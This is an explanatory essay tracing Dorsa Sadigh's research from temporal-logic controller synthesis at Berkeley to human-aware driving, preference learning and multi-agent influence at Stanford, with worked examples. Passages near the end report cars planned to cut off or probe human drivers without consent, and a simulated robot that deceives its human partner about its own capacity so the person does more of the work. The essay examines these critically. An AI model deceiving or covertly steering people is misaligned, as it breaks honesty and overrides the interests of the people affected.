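# Dorsa Sadigh's career, from formal methods at Berkeley to robot learning at Stanford

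## Studies and formal methods at Berkeley, to 2016

Dorsa Sadigh works on robot learning and human-robot interaction. She is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering at Stanford University, a senior fellow of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and a researcher at Google DeepMind. Stanford HAI's profile *Dorsa Sadigh* lists her interest as algorithms for adaptive agents that can learn from and interact with people. Her first papers were instead about how to guarantee that a controller obeys a written rule.

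Sadigh earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012, and stayed in the same department for her doctorate. As an undergraduate she did research on model-based design in Edward Lee's group. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), she thanks her advisers, Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry. She credits Seshia with drawing her to research, and recalls that Sastry took a chance on her after she made a pitch to him in a campus lift in 2012. Seshia works on formal methods, which he extends to AI in vehicles in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Sastry works on control, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and in 2013 he and three colleagues published a paper on predictive control that learns while remaining provably safe. Sadigh's early work combines the two fields.

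Stanford's early profile *Dorsa Sadigh* lists her student honours. The Berkeley department gave her its Arthur M. Hopkin award in 2011 and its Leon O. Chua award in 2016. In 2013 she won graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) programme. She also received the Google Anita Borg Scholarship in 2016.

### Rules that a program can check

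Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does so. Chip designers use them routinely. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which an engineer gives a program a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The program reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the program typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

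In controller synthesis, the engineer starts with the rule, and an algorithm computes a controller guaranteed to satisfy it, provided that the model of the environment is right. The controller is a policy, meaning that it determines the robot's next action from what the robot observes.

Such rules need a language of their own, because a car can be safe now and unsafe a second later. Temporal logic supplies one. Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes statements that are true or false at each moment, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time: G for "at every moment from now on", F for "at some moment", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". "Always keep a safe gap, and eventually reach the exit" becomes

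G (safe gap) ∧ F (at exit)

where ∧ means "and". The operators also nest. GF p demands that p come true again and again without end; FG p demands that p eventually become true and stay true.

No finite recording can show that a car obeys an open-ended G, since the car might still break the rule later. Signal temporal logic (STL) allows a time window on each operator, and it replaces the true-or-false statements with inequalities between measured quantities. Suppose that a safe gap is anything over 10 metres, that the exit lies 35 metres ahead and that the car has four seconds. The rule is then

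G[0,4] (gap − 10 > 0) ∧ F[0,4] (distance − 35 > 0)

and an invented drive, with one reading a second, might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead (m) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Gap − 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance travelled (m) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Distance − 35 | −35 | −25 | −15 | −5 | 5 |

The gap margin is positive in every column, so the G part holds. The distance margin doesn't turn positive until four seconds, but the F part requires only one positive value, so it holds too, and the car obeys the rule.

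STL can also measure how well the drive satisfied the rule. *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) uses a robustness score that takes the smallest margin for G, the largest for F, and the smaller of the two results for "and". Here the score is the smaller of 1 and 5, so the car obeyed the rule with one metre to spare. If the gap had shrunk to 9 metres at the third second, the score would have been −1, even though the car reached the exit.

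In her thesis Sadigh likens this score to a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour so that a machine can search for behaviour that scores highly. The comparison makes her later move to robot learning look less abrupt. An optimiser can use either, and the difference is whether an engineer writes the formula or a program estimates it from people.

### Controllers from rules

Sadigh had combined rules with rewards earlier, in a paper on systems that behave partly at random. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) start with an LTL rule and a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to one of several next states with fixed probabilities that the controller does not know in advance. They use a standard construction to turn the rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows the system's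 run and tracks its progress against the rule. A run that satisfies the rule must visit the automaton's good states infinitely often and its bad states only finitely often. The method pairs every state of the system with every state of the automaton, gives good pairs a positive reward and bad pairs a negative one, and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy by trial and error.

This works when the discount factor γ and the penalty are set suitably. The learner discounts future rewards by γ per step, so a value close to 1 makes it worthwhile to keep returning to good states forever. A large enough penalty deters the learner from repeatedly returning to bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues proved that if some policy satisfies the rule with probability one, then for suitable values of γ and the penalty, any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward will find such a policy. They acknowledged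 that online learning has no firm guarantee of reaching that maximum.

They first tried the method on a five-by-five grid, where an agent had to keep visiting regions A and B and never enter C. Its movements were unreliable. A command to go up and right moved it up with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.4, and otherwise left it where it was. The agent could in principle stay stuck forever, but with probability zero, so the theorem applied, and the learner converged to a policy that satisfied the rule.

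The other test simulated two junctions with traffic lights. The rule required queues on two of the roads to eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer, queues on the other two to repeatedly drop to 10 or fewer, and one light to hold for at least 45 seconds so that pedestrians could cross. A fixed cycle of lights broke the rule, as did a controller based on an approximate traffic model, though the controller did much better. After further learning on the true simulated traffic, the controller often satisfied the rule, but the experiment did not show that it always would. Another drawback was the number of combined states, which reached 11,840 for only four stretches of road and one rule.

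The traffic case showed that the 2014 paper had left open what the method achieves when no policy can satisfy the rule with certainty. The paper conjectured that suitable rewards would still yield the policy most likely to satisfy it. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, later achieved this with a different scheme of rewards and discounts.

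LTL requires the engineer to divide a continuous world into cells, as the traffic model did with its queues. The STL paper of 2015 avoids this step and also handles a harder case, in which the environment may act as an adversary. Raman and colleagues compute the controller iteratively. The algorithm picks one environment behaviour that fits the stated assumptions and finds control inputs that satisfy the rule against it. It then searches for the environment behaviour that gives those inputs the lowest robustness score. If that score is positive, the inputs satisfy the rule for every behaviour the assumptions allow. Otherwise the algorithm adds this counterexample to a list and looks for inputs that work against the whole list. Each round is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables, a type that commercial solvers handle well at moderate size. For rules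 without an end date, the controller plans over a limited horizon, carries out the first step and plans again.

The test cases were a building's heating and ventilation system and two cars at a crossing. In the thesis version of the driving case, the algorithm controls one car's acceleration and treats the other car's acceleration as the disturbance. Whenever the cars come within two metres of each other, the controlled car must stop for two seconds; otherwise it should travel at about one metre per second. In simulation, it stopped at the eighth second, let the other car pass and drove on.

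The loop may never end if the environment has infinitely many options, and a shortcut that keeps only the latest counterexample can alternate between two of them. A more basic limit is that the other driver is modeled only as an acceleration, which the algorithm chooses to do the most harm.

Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, replaced the worst case with probabilities. Ashish Kapoor was at Microsoft Research in Redmond, where Sadigh spent the summer of 2014, and they presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2016. Their probabilistic STL lets a rule refer to quantities that the robot only estimates, such as the position of an obstacle according to a classifier that learns from sensor readings. The basic statement has the form

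P(α·x < 0) > 1 − ε

Here x is the robot's state, α stands for the classifier's uncertain weights, and ε is the risk the engineer will tolerate. If α follows a bell curve, the condition is that the expected value of α·x plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be below zero. The multiple is about 1.64 for a 5% risk and 0.84 for a 20% risk. Greater uncertainty about α requires a wider safety margin. The constraint changes as the robot moves because new sensor data change the estimate of α.

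In one simulation, a quadrotor had to fly under a ceiling whose position it did not know. Its first planned path would have gone through the ceiling because the early estimate was wrong. The estimate improved as readings came in, the planner revised the path at each step, and the quadrotor arrived safely.

In a second simulation, a car was turning right at a red light while another car approached. The controller turned first when it treated the other car's speed as certain, but waited when it treated the speed as uncertain and had to be 80% confident of avoiding a collision.

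These guarantees hold only relative to the classifier's estimate, as that first flight plan shows, and they apply to each moment separately. If the risks at different moments were independent and each step had a 95% chance of going well, 20 steps would all go well only about 36% of the time. Speed is also a concern, since Sadigh and Kapoor report under two seconds for each optimisation, while the simulated quadrotor needed a decision every 0.03 seconds.

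Research on the subject has continued. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) cites both the 2015 and the 2016 paper, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) cites the 2015 paper.

### The parts that resist specification

In July 2016 Sadigh and her two advisers posted the first version of "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence", a white paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University on safety and control for AI. In the October 2017 revision, they name five obstacles to proving AI systems correct and propose a principle for each. Communications of the ACM published a journal version in July 2022.

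| Challenge | Where the difficulty lies | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every relevant variable of rush-hour traffic, let alone every behaviour | Derive the assumptions that the system relies on, monitor them as it runs, and gather data actively |
| Writing the specification | It is unclear what a formal rule for an object recogniser would even say | Specify the whole system's behaviour, and use measures of degree as well as yes or no |
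| Modelling systems that learn | Neural networks are large, and training on new data changes them | Build simpler abstractions of learned parts, and have them explain their outputs |
| Computational engines | Most existing tools answer yes-or-no questions, and continuous, random systems strain them | Develop randomised and quantitative methods for testing, training and verification |
| Design that is correct by construction | No theory covers systems that mix learned and conventional parts | Synthesise from examples under a formal rule, and back up design-time proofs with run-time checks |

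The first row is especially hard when the environment includes people. Verifiers normally handle an unknown environment by assuming it can behave in more ways than it really does, since a proof that covers all of those behaviours also covers the real ones. This is harmless for a microchip, but Seshia and colleagues argue that in city traffic it would produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. The natural alternative is to learn a model of the driver from data. They point to inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a person's reward function from their actions, but its accuracy depends on features that a designer picks by hand and on the amount and quality of the data. A proof about a car among human drivers would then rest on an uncertain model, and they want the proof to account for that uncertainty explicitly.

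Learned components raise a different difficulty. A car's vision module has to tell humans from other objects, but no one has a formula over pixels that defines what a human looks like. In the paper, Seshia and colleagues specify the car's behaviour instead of the module's, requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement is easy to write down and is in effect the G half of the worked example above. The car's safety still depends on the vision module, however, because a car cannot keep its distance from a cyclist it has failed to detect. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can synthesise a fully correct autonomous car in advance, and they recommend run-time checks with a simpler, verified controller in reserve.

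In Stanford Engineering's profile *Dorsa Sadigh*, Sadigh says she spent the first three years of her doctorate on whether autonomous cars could be proved safe. She then came to think that one of the biggest problems was understanding how humans interact with such cars and how the cars influence them. When a driver slows down because a robot car has edged towards the lane, the reaction is neither adversarial nor random, and the controllers of 2015 and 2016 had no model of it. By 2016 she was working on one with Anca Dragan, who had recently joined the Berkeley faculty.

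## Modelling human drivers and learning preferences, 2016 to 2017

Sadigh says Dragan was the first woman among her advisers and mentors. In Stanford Engineering's profile, Sadigh says she hadn't been able to see herself in the men who came before. Watching Dragan build a research group, she realised for the first time that she could become a professor too. In her thesis acknowledgements, Sadigh thanks Dragan for being both caring and candid, and quotes "That was horrible!" as a typical verdict.

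### Planning through the driver's reaction

Self-driving cars of the time treated other drivers as moving obstacles. A planner might assume that the driver in the next lane would hold a constant speed, or could do anything within certain limits, and then keep clear of that driver. Sadigh counts her own controllers from 2015 and 2016 as examples of this approach. A car that plans this way waits for a gap and never edges over to see whether another driver will make room.

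Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built the driver's reaction into the plan. To do so they first needed to know what drivers care about, and they used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate it. They recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. They assumed that this driver was trying, imperfectly, to maximise a reward function with five features: distance from the road's edges, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from other cars. The reward at each moment is

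r_H = w · φ

where φ holds the values of the features and w holds a weight for each. Only the weights come from data. Adding up r_H over a stretch of driving gives a total, R_H, and the model makes driving with a higher total exponentially more likely:

P(u_H | w) = exp(R_H(u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(u)) du

Here u_H is the driver's sequence of steering and acceleration, and the integral runs over every sequence the driver could have chosen. The estimated w is the value that makes the recorded driving most probable. A driver who often squeezed past other cars to keep up speed would get a large weight on speed and a small one on distance from other cars.

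The weights alone don't settle what a driver will do next, because the driver and the car each respond to the other. Game theory offers a full treatment of such a situation, but Sadigh and colleagues set it aside. No known method could compute the solution for continuous movements, and people don't work out game-theoretic equilibria on the way to work. In their simpler version, the driver correctly guesses what the car will do over the next few moments and picks the best response. The planning problem then has one optimisation nested inside another:

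u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The first line models the human driver. In the second, the car searches for the controls, u_R, that maximize its reward, R_R, given the driver's predicted response to each candidate plan. Like the 2015 controller, the car replans after each step.

In an invented example, a car has merged ahead of a human driver and is travelling at r metres per second. The driver would like to go at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the car in front, so the driver's reward is R_H = −(h − 30)² − (h − r)², where h is the driver's speed. The reward is highest halfway between the two speeds, at h* = (30 + r)/2. If the car travels at 20 metres per second, the driver chooses 25, and each further drop of 1 metre per second in the car's speed lowers the driver's by half a metre per second. A planner that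 controls the car and is rewarded for slowing the driver would therefore brake.

Real plans involve many controls and no tidy formula for the response, so the planner has to find that "half" another way. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must remain zero when the car's plan shifts slightly. Differentiating that condition gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

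which in the invented case is −(−4)⁻¹ · 2 = ½. With this slope the planner can improve its plan step by step, in close to real time.

In the user study, ten people with at least two years' driving experience drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The robot car's reward covered only its own driving in the control runs, and had an extra term for some effect on the human driver in the others.

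| Effect that the extra term rewarded | What the car planned | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| The driver slows down | Merge in front of the driver | They drove more slowly |
| The driver moves left, or right | Block two lanes | They moved to the intended side |
| The driver crosses a junction first | Back up slightly | More of them went first |

These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation, without anyone programming them. Every effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001). In the slowing test, people's behaviour changed in the predicted direction but didn't match that of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The study had only ten participants, in a simulator where a crash hurts nobody, so it can't show how strongly drivers would react on a road. The planner also handled only one other driver, and Sadigh writes that it isn't clear how to formulate the problem with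 several.

A second paper from 2016, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, is about differences between drivers. The car starts out unsure whether the driver is attentive or distracted. It models each type with a separate reward function, and the one for distracted drivers puts less weight on avoiding collisions. The car's own reward includes a term for how much it expects to reduce its uncertainty, so it favours movements that would draw different reactions from the two types, such as nudging into the driver's lane, braking slightly in front of them or inching into a junction. In the study, eight people drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone. The car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, and its estimates were significantly more accurate when it probed than when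 it only watched. Sadigh also found that the car's ordinary reward did not keep it safe enough, as in some cases the simulated car came dangerously close to the person's vehicle or hit it.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two papers and added experiments in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They report that a car is more efficient when its planning accounts for how the driver will react to its actions than when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

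### Asking which behaviour is better

Inverse reinforcement learning depends on demonstrations, which people can't always give. Few can coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm, and a driver can only show how they drive, which may differ from how they want a car to drive them. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used preference queries instead. In each query, a person watches two short drives that start from the same situation and picks the better one.

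The reward is again a weighted sum, now over a whole trajectory ξ:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) holds the feature totals. People are less consistent when two options are close, so the model gives each answer a probability:

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

Two drives with equal reward each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the better drive's chance grows with the difference in reward. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the probability of that answer under that w, then rescales the results to add up to one.

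In an invented example, each drive has two features, progress and clearance from other cars. Drive A scores 3 for progress and 1 for clearance, while drive B scores 1 and 3, so A minus B is (2, −2). The program assigns equal probability to three weight vectors, and the person chooses B.

| Candidate | Weights (progress, clearance) | w · difference | P(A) | P(B) | Belief before | Belief after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
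| Hurried | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Balanced | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cautious | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

One answer has made the cautious candidate five times as likely as the hurried one, and it hasn't ruled anything out.

The program also has to choose what to ask. Suppose it had offered a drive A that beat B by 2 on both features. All three candidates would have given A a probability of 0.88, so neither answer would have changed the beliefs. The method scores each query by how much probability the less helpful of its two possible answers is expected to remove from the candidates. The first query scores 0.5 and the second 0.12. Sadigh shows that this is equivalent to choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

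If queries were scored only by how evenly the answers would split, a choice between two identical drives would look ideal, even though the answer would teach nothing. The working algorithm uses a simpler update that lowers the probability only of reward weights inconsistent with the answer. No weights are inconsistent with either answer when the drives are identical, so the query would leave the probabilities unchanged.

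In the actual problem the weights vary continuously, and the program represents its beliefs by random samples. It also builds each query from scratch, choosing the starting positions, the other car's path and two drives that obey the car's physics. Sadigh proves that, with about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, the method removes at least 95% as much volume from the space of weights as that strategy would. The proof ignores sampling errors and assumes the program always finds the best query, which it may not.

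In simulation, an ideal user with hidden weights answered the program's questions. The learned weights approached the hidden ones significantly faster when the program selected its queries for information than when it didn't. Building queries from scratch was also faster than picking them from a fixed set, but only when the queries had to correspond to possible drives. When Sadigh let the program compare arbitrary feature differences, the fixed set did just as well.

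In a more modest test with people, each person answered ten queries, which adjusted a set of starting weights, and then rated drives on a seven-point scale. People preferred the drive from their learned weights to drives from altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can tailor a car to its owner. Sadigh blames the similarity on the limited features and simulator. The small amount of information in each answer also limits the method. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, a 2019 paper from Sadigh's later group at Stanford, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues call learning from preferences alone "very inefficient".

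### Drivers who depart from the model

The planner's weights came from one person, and other drivers will behave differently. Sadigh concedes that her human model would fail in adversarial situations and that a rational reward function can't explain what people do in many accidents. A bad prediction is also more dangerous for this kind of car than for a cautious one, because the car may pull into a gap that is big enough only if the other driver brakes.

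Her thesis contains a test for this problem, and the work appears in Stanford's list of her publications as *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (2019). The test assumes that the driver's true reward differs from the learned one by less than some amount δ, whatever the driver does. It holds the car's plan fixed and looks for the driver's action that would be worst for the car, among all the actions that such a driver might consider best. Sadigh proved that these are simply the actions for which

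R_H(u_H) > R_H(u_H*) − 2δ

The factor of two arises because the learned reward may undervalue the action the driver actually prefers by up to δ and overvalue the predicted action by up to δ. As in the 2015 controller, there is an opponent, but it can now choose only actions that a slightly different driver might take.

In the simulated lane change, the search found a violation once δ reached 0.11. A junction crossing failed at 0.025, and at 0.05 the cars collided. To see which errors were realistic, Sadigh asked a person to compare drives in 100 queries. When someone prefers the drive that the learned reward ranks lower, the reward's error in comparing the two drives must be at least the gap between their scores. From the answers she estimated how large such errors tend to be and chose δ = 0.1, with a stated confidence of 0.74. With that bound, the lane change passes narrowly and the junction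 crossing fails, although both had looked safe when the human driver was assumed to behave as predicted.

A pass doesn't prove safety, because the level of 0.74 is low for a safety claim, the search can miss the worst action, and the drives people say they prefer may not match how they drive. A failure isn't conclusive either, since a real car would revise its plan as soon as the driver did something unexpected.

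### Influence without consent

Even a perfect model of human drivers would not resolve one ethical objection, which is that the driver in the next lane never agreed to let a machine manage their speed. In the 2016 study, the car was rewarded for slowing the person down as an end in itself, and its reward had no term for what that person wanted. MIT Technology Review, which honoured Sadigh in 2021, described the simulated car as learning to cut drivers off and to force them out of their lane by swerving towards them. A later account of the research, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, says the aim is to influence people "toward safer outcomes". The mathematics doesn't require that aim, so the same planner would work just as well for a passenger in a hurry.

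Drivers often influence one another without asking permission, and merging into dense traffic depends on somebody giving way. This is a good defence of a car that edges towards a lane and retreats if the other driver holds their speed, but a weaker one of a car that brakes in front of someone to find out whether they are looking at their phone. In the second case, the driver bears a risk so that the car can collect information. Participants in a simulator study have at least agreed to take part. Designers could add the driver's reward to the car's, so that the car would account for the inconvenience it causes, but they would still decide how much that inconvenience counts.

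### The doctoral thesis

Sadigh completed her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy: Control, Learning, and Verification*, in the summer of 2017. Seshia and Sastry co-chaired the committee, and Dragan and Francesco Borrelli were the other members. The first part, on interaction-aware control, covers the driving papers, preference learning and the robustness test. The second part, on safe control, covers the work on temporal logic and includes two chapters on what to do when no controller can satisfy the rules.

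One of those chapters, which grew out of work with Wenchao Li, is about cars that drive themselves most of the time but occasionally need a person to take over. The controller must predict a possible violation early enough for the driver to react, involve the driver only when necessary, and follow its rules until then. In the other chapter, a program finds which rules conflict and proposes the smallest change that would make the task possible. During a simulated lane change, the controller ran out of safe options after 1.2 seconds, and the program proposed raising the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54, in the simulator's units. For a left turn across traffic, where Sadigh had ruled out changing the traffic-light rules, it proposed an acceleration limit of 11.9. No car could accelerate twelve times as hard, but the proposal could still show an engineer where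 the conflict lies.

The robustness test most closely combines the three subjects in the thesis title, using a learned reward function, a controller that plans with it and a search for violations. Elsewhere, the planner that influences drivers has no safety proof, and the controllers with safety proofs don't model how a driver reacts to them. To bring the subjects closer together, Sadigh suggests future work that uses the harmful driver actions found by the test to make the controller more resilient while it runs.

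*VeHICaL Overview* (Seshia, 2017), a set of September 2017 slides on a Berkeley research project, listed Sadigh among the recent graduates. She was by then an assistant professor at Stanford.

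## Professor at Stanford and head of the ILIAD group, from 2017

Sadigh's Stanford post was joint between computer science and electrical engineering. A 2017 Stanford biography listed her interests as control theory, formal methods and human-robot interaction. By January 2022, Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Dorsa Sadigh receives Okawa Foundation Research Grant* (2022) listed them as robotics, machine learning and control theory. Formal methods was no longer listed, but some work in the area continued. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* includes a 2023 paper on a faster solver for the kind of optimisation problem that the 2015 controller relied on.

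Sadigh leads the Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD). The earliest dated entry on its home page is from winter 2018. Its stated mission is to develop theoretical foundations for human-robot and human-AI interaction. The group works on learning and control algorithms that draw on game theory, cognitive science and optimisation, and on practical methods that let robots "coordinate, collaborate, compete, or influence humans". Influencing people, which had caused the ethical trouble in the driving studies, is one of the group's stated goals.

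### Asking questions in batches

The 2017 preference method needed few questions, but in the driving simulator it took an average of 79 seconds to prepare each one. Someone answering 100 questions would have spent more than two hours waiting. Erdem Bıyık, who started his doctorate with Sadigh in 2017, worked with her on a faster version that prepared ten questions at a time (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*).

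The program draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories once, at the start, and computes the feature difference for each pair. For each batch, it scores the pairs by how uncertain the person's answer is, keeps the 200 most uncertain and picks ten of those. The person answers all ten before the program updates its estimate of their preferences.

Taking the ten highest-scoring queries works badly because similar queries get similar scores, so the person ends up answering almost the same question ten times. Bıyık and Sadigh tried several remedies, and successive elimination did best on average. It finds the two most similar queries, drops the one whose answer is less uncertain, and repeats until ten remain.

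In an invented example, four queries have feature differences of 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.3 and uncertainty scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.84, respectively. The program may ask two of them. The two highest-scoring queries, at 0.1 and 0.2, are nearly identical. Successive elimination compares those two first and drops the one at 0.2. It then compares the queries at 1.0 and 1.3 and drops the one at 1.3, so the person gets two quite different questions.

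The most uncertain query never loses a comparison, so it always stays in the batch, and a weaker form of the 2017 guarantee still holds. With batches of ten, the guarantee allows for about thirty times as many questions as the best strategy would need, instead of about three times. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that the program learns nothing from the other nine answers in each batch.

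| Simulated task | Seconds per query, one at a time | Seconds per query, successive elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimming | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tossing a ball | 149.3 | 3.9 |

On a simple linear test system, the faster batch methods needed more queries than the one-at-a-time method to reach a given accuracy, and random queries did worst. On the landing and tossing tasks, however, the one-at-a-time method learned less well than the batch methods, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to its optimiser settling on poor queries. The times aren't perfectly comparable, since the batch methods chose from ready-made pairs while the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that the one-at-a-time method would still be slow with ready-made pairs because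 it has to re-estimate the weights after each answer.

They also recruited ten people, who answered 150 queries. For driving, about 70 answers were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed. People's driving preferences were again very similar, although one person preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. People differed much more on the tossing task, which had two baskets. Three wanted the ball in the red basket, while others aimed for the green one and disagreed about whether red was better than a miss. The 2017 study had left it unclear whether the method could tell people apart. It evidently can when they want different things, but 100 questions about tossing a ball are a lot for one person to answer.

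*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Sadigh, 2024) later used determinantal point processes, probability models that favour varied sets, to choose batches.

### Partners who change their strategy

The 2016 driving planner assumed that a person's reward function stayed the same, but a driver who gets stuck behind a robot car that brakes for no reason may well overtake it the next day. Sadigh told Computer Vision News (2021) that one of her group's most interesting directions was studying repeated interactions and the conventions that emerge from them.

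Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had a robot learn how its partner's strategy changes from one encounter to the next. The paper won the best paper award at that year's Conference on Robot Learning. It represents the partner's strategy in encounter i by a short list of numbers, z_i, which stays fixed during the encounter and then changes:

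z_{i+1} ~ f( · | z_i, τ_i)

Here τ_i is the record of the robot's observations, actions and rewards in encounter i, and f gives the probabilities of the partner's next strategy. The robot never observes z and nobody labels it, so a neural network called the encoder estimates z_{i+1} from τ_i as eight numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict the robot's observations and rewards at each step of the next encounter. Training adjusts both networks to improve these predictions. The eight numbers help only if they carry information about what the partner will do, so they come to represent the partner's strategy. Unlike the 2016 planner, this method doesn't need the partner's reward function.

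The robot's policy takes the eight numbers as an input, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise reward over many encounters. The reward has no term for influencing the partner. The robot learns to do so because its actions in one encounter affect the partner's strategy in the next, and some strategies let the robot get more reward.

In a simple simulation that illustrates this, a robot tries to get close to a target hidden on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise before the next round if the robot finishes inside the circle, and the same distance counterclockwise if it finishes outside. A rival method, whose model ignored the robot's effect on the target, learned to wait in the middle of the circle. When Xie and colleagues' method optimized for only the current round, the robot followed the target accurately. When it optimized for future rounds too, the robot overshot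 and undershot so that the target swung back and forth near the robot's starting point.

The main experiment was air hockey between two robot arms with seven joints each. After each shot, the striker changed its aim to avoid where the other robot had last blocked. Random movement blocked 18% of shots. Ordinary reinforcement learning specialised in one half of the table and reached 44% over the last 100 shots, while the new method blocked 91%. The blocker also earned a bonus for saves on the left. The version not trained to influence the striker faced an even spread of shots, but the full version drew 41% of them to the left. The striker never aimed at the same place twice running, so no blocker could have drawn more than about half of the shots to the left.

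The human test had only one player, an expert who practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots at each of two policies, aiming away from the last block as the robot striker had done. Ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18 shots and the new method blocked 29, but this was the version that anticipates the opponent without trying to influence them. The influencing version was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a human's shots were less precise. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten players, but pandemic restrictions on laboratory access prevented it. They therefore showed that a robot can influence a programmed opponent that follows a simple rule, but not that it can influence a person.

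Consent is a harder question here than in the 2016 study. One of the paper's examples is a car that builds up a driver's trust over repeated commutes so that it can slow them down near roadworks. A plan that unfolds over a week is much harder for a driver to notice than a car braking. Sadigh and Losey, then a postdoctoral researcher in her group, had also studied outright deception. MIT Technology Review describes their simulated robot, which could carry two plates to a table but led its human partner to believe it could carry only one, so that the human did more of the work. They had in mind uses such as stroke rehabilitation, where a patient may do more if the robot does less. Influence is easier to justify there than on the commute, since the patient has at least chosen the goal.

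In 2021 Stanford ILIAD followed the air hockey paper with *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* and a study of the conventions that people and AI systems develop when they work together.

### Learning from preferences without a reward function

Bıyık's method, like the one from 2017, used people's answers to estimate a reward function, then used an optimiser to find behaviour that scored well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots as well as robots, has the same two stages. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed how to learn a policy directly from preferences, without first estimating a reward function.

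Hejna and colleagues assumed, following earlier work by Knox and others, that people judge clips by regret, or how far the robot's actions fall short of the best ones available. They questioned the usual account, which the 2017 method shared, that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door, and it doesn't get there in either clip. Both totals are zero, so under the usual account people would be equally likely to choose either clip, even if the robot walks towards the door in one and away from it in the other.

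For a single action a in situation s, the advantage A*(s, a) measures this shortfall as a negative number. If we leave out the discount on later steps, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(ΣA*₁) / [exp(ΣA*₁) + exp(ΣA*₂)]

where each sum runs over the actions in one clip. The next step uses a known result about policies that earn a small bonus for staying random. For the best such policy, π*,

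A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues substituted the right-hand side into the preference formula. The advantage disappears, and the only unknown left is the policy.

In an invented example, each clip contains two actions. The current policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected clip 0.5 and 0.8. With α = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities within each clip, which gives 0.2 for the preferred clip and 0.4 for the rejected one. The policy therefore assigns the person's actual choice a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. Training changes the policy to raise that number. If the 0.4 rises to 0.6 and the 0.8 falls to 0.4, it becomes 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, and the robot is more likely to act as the person wanted.

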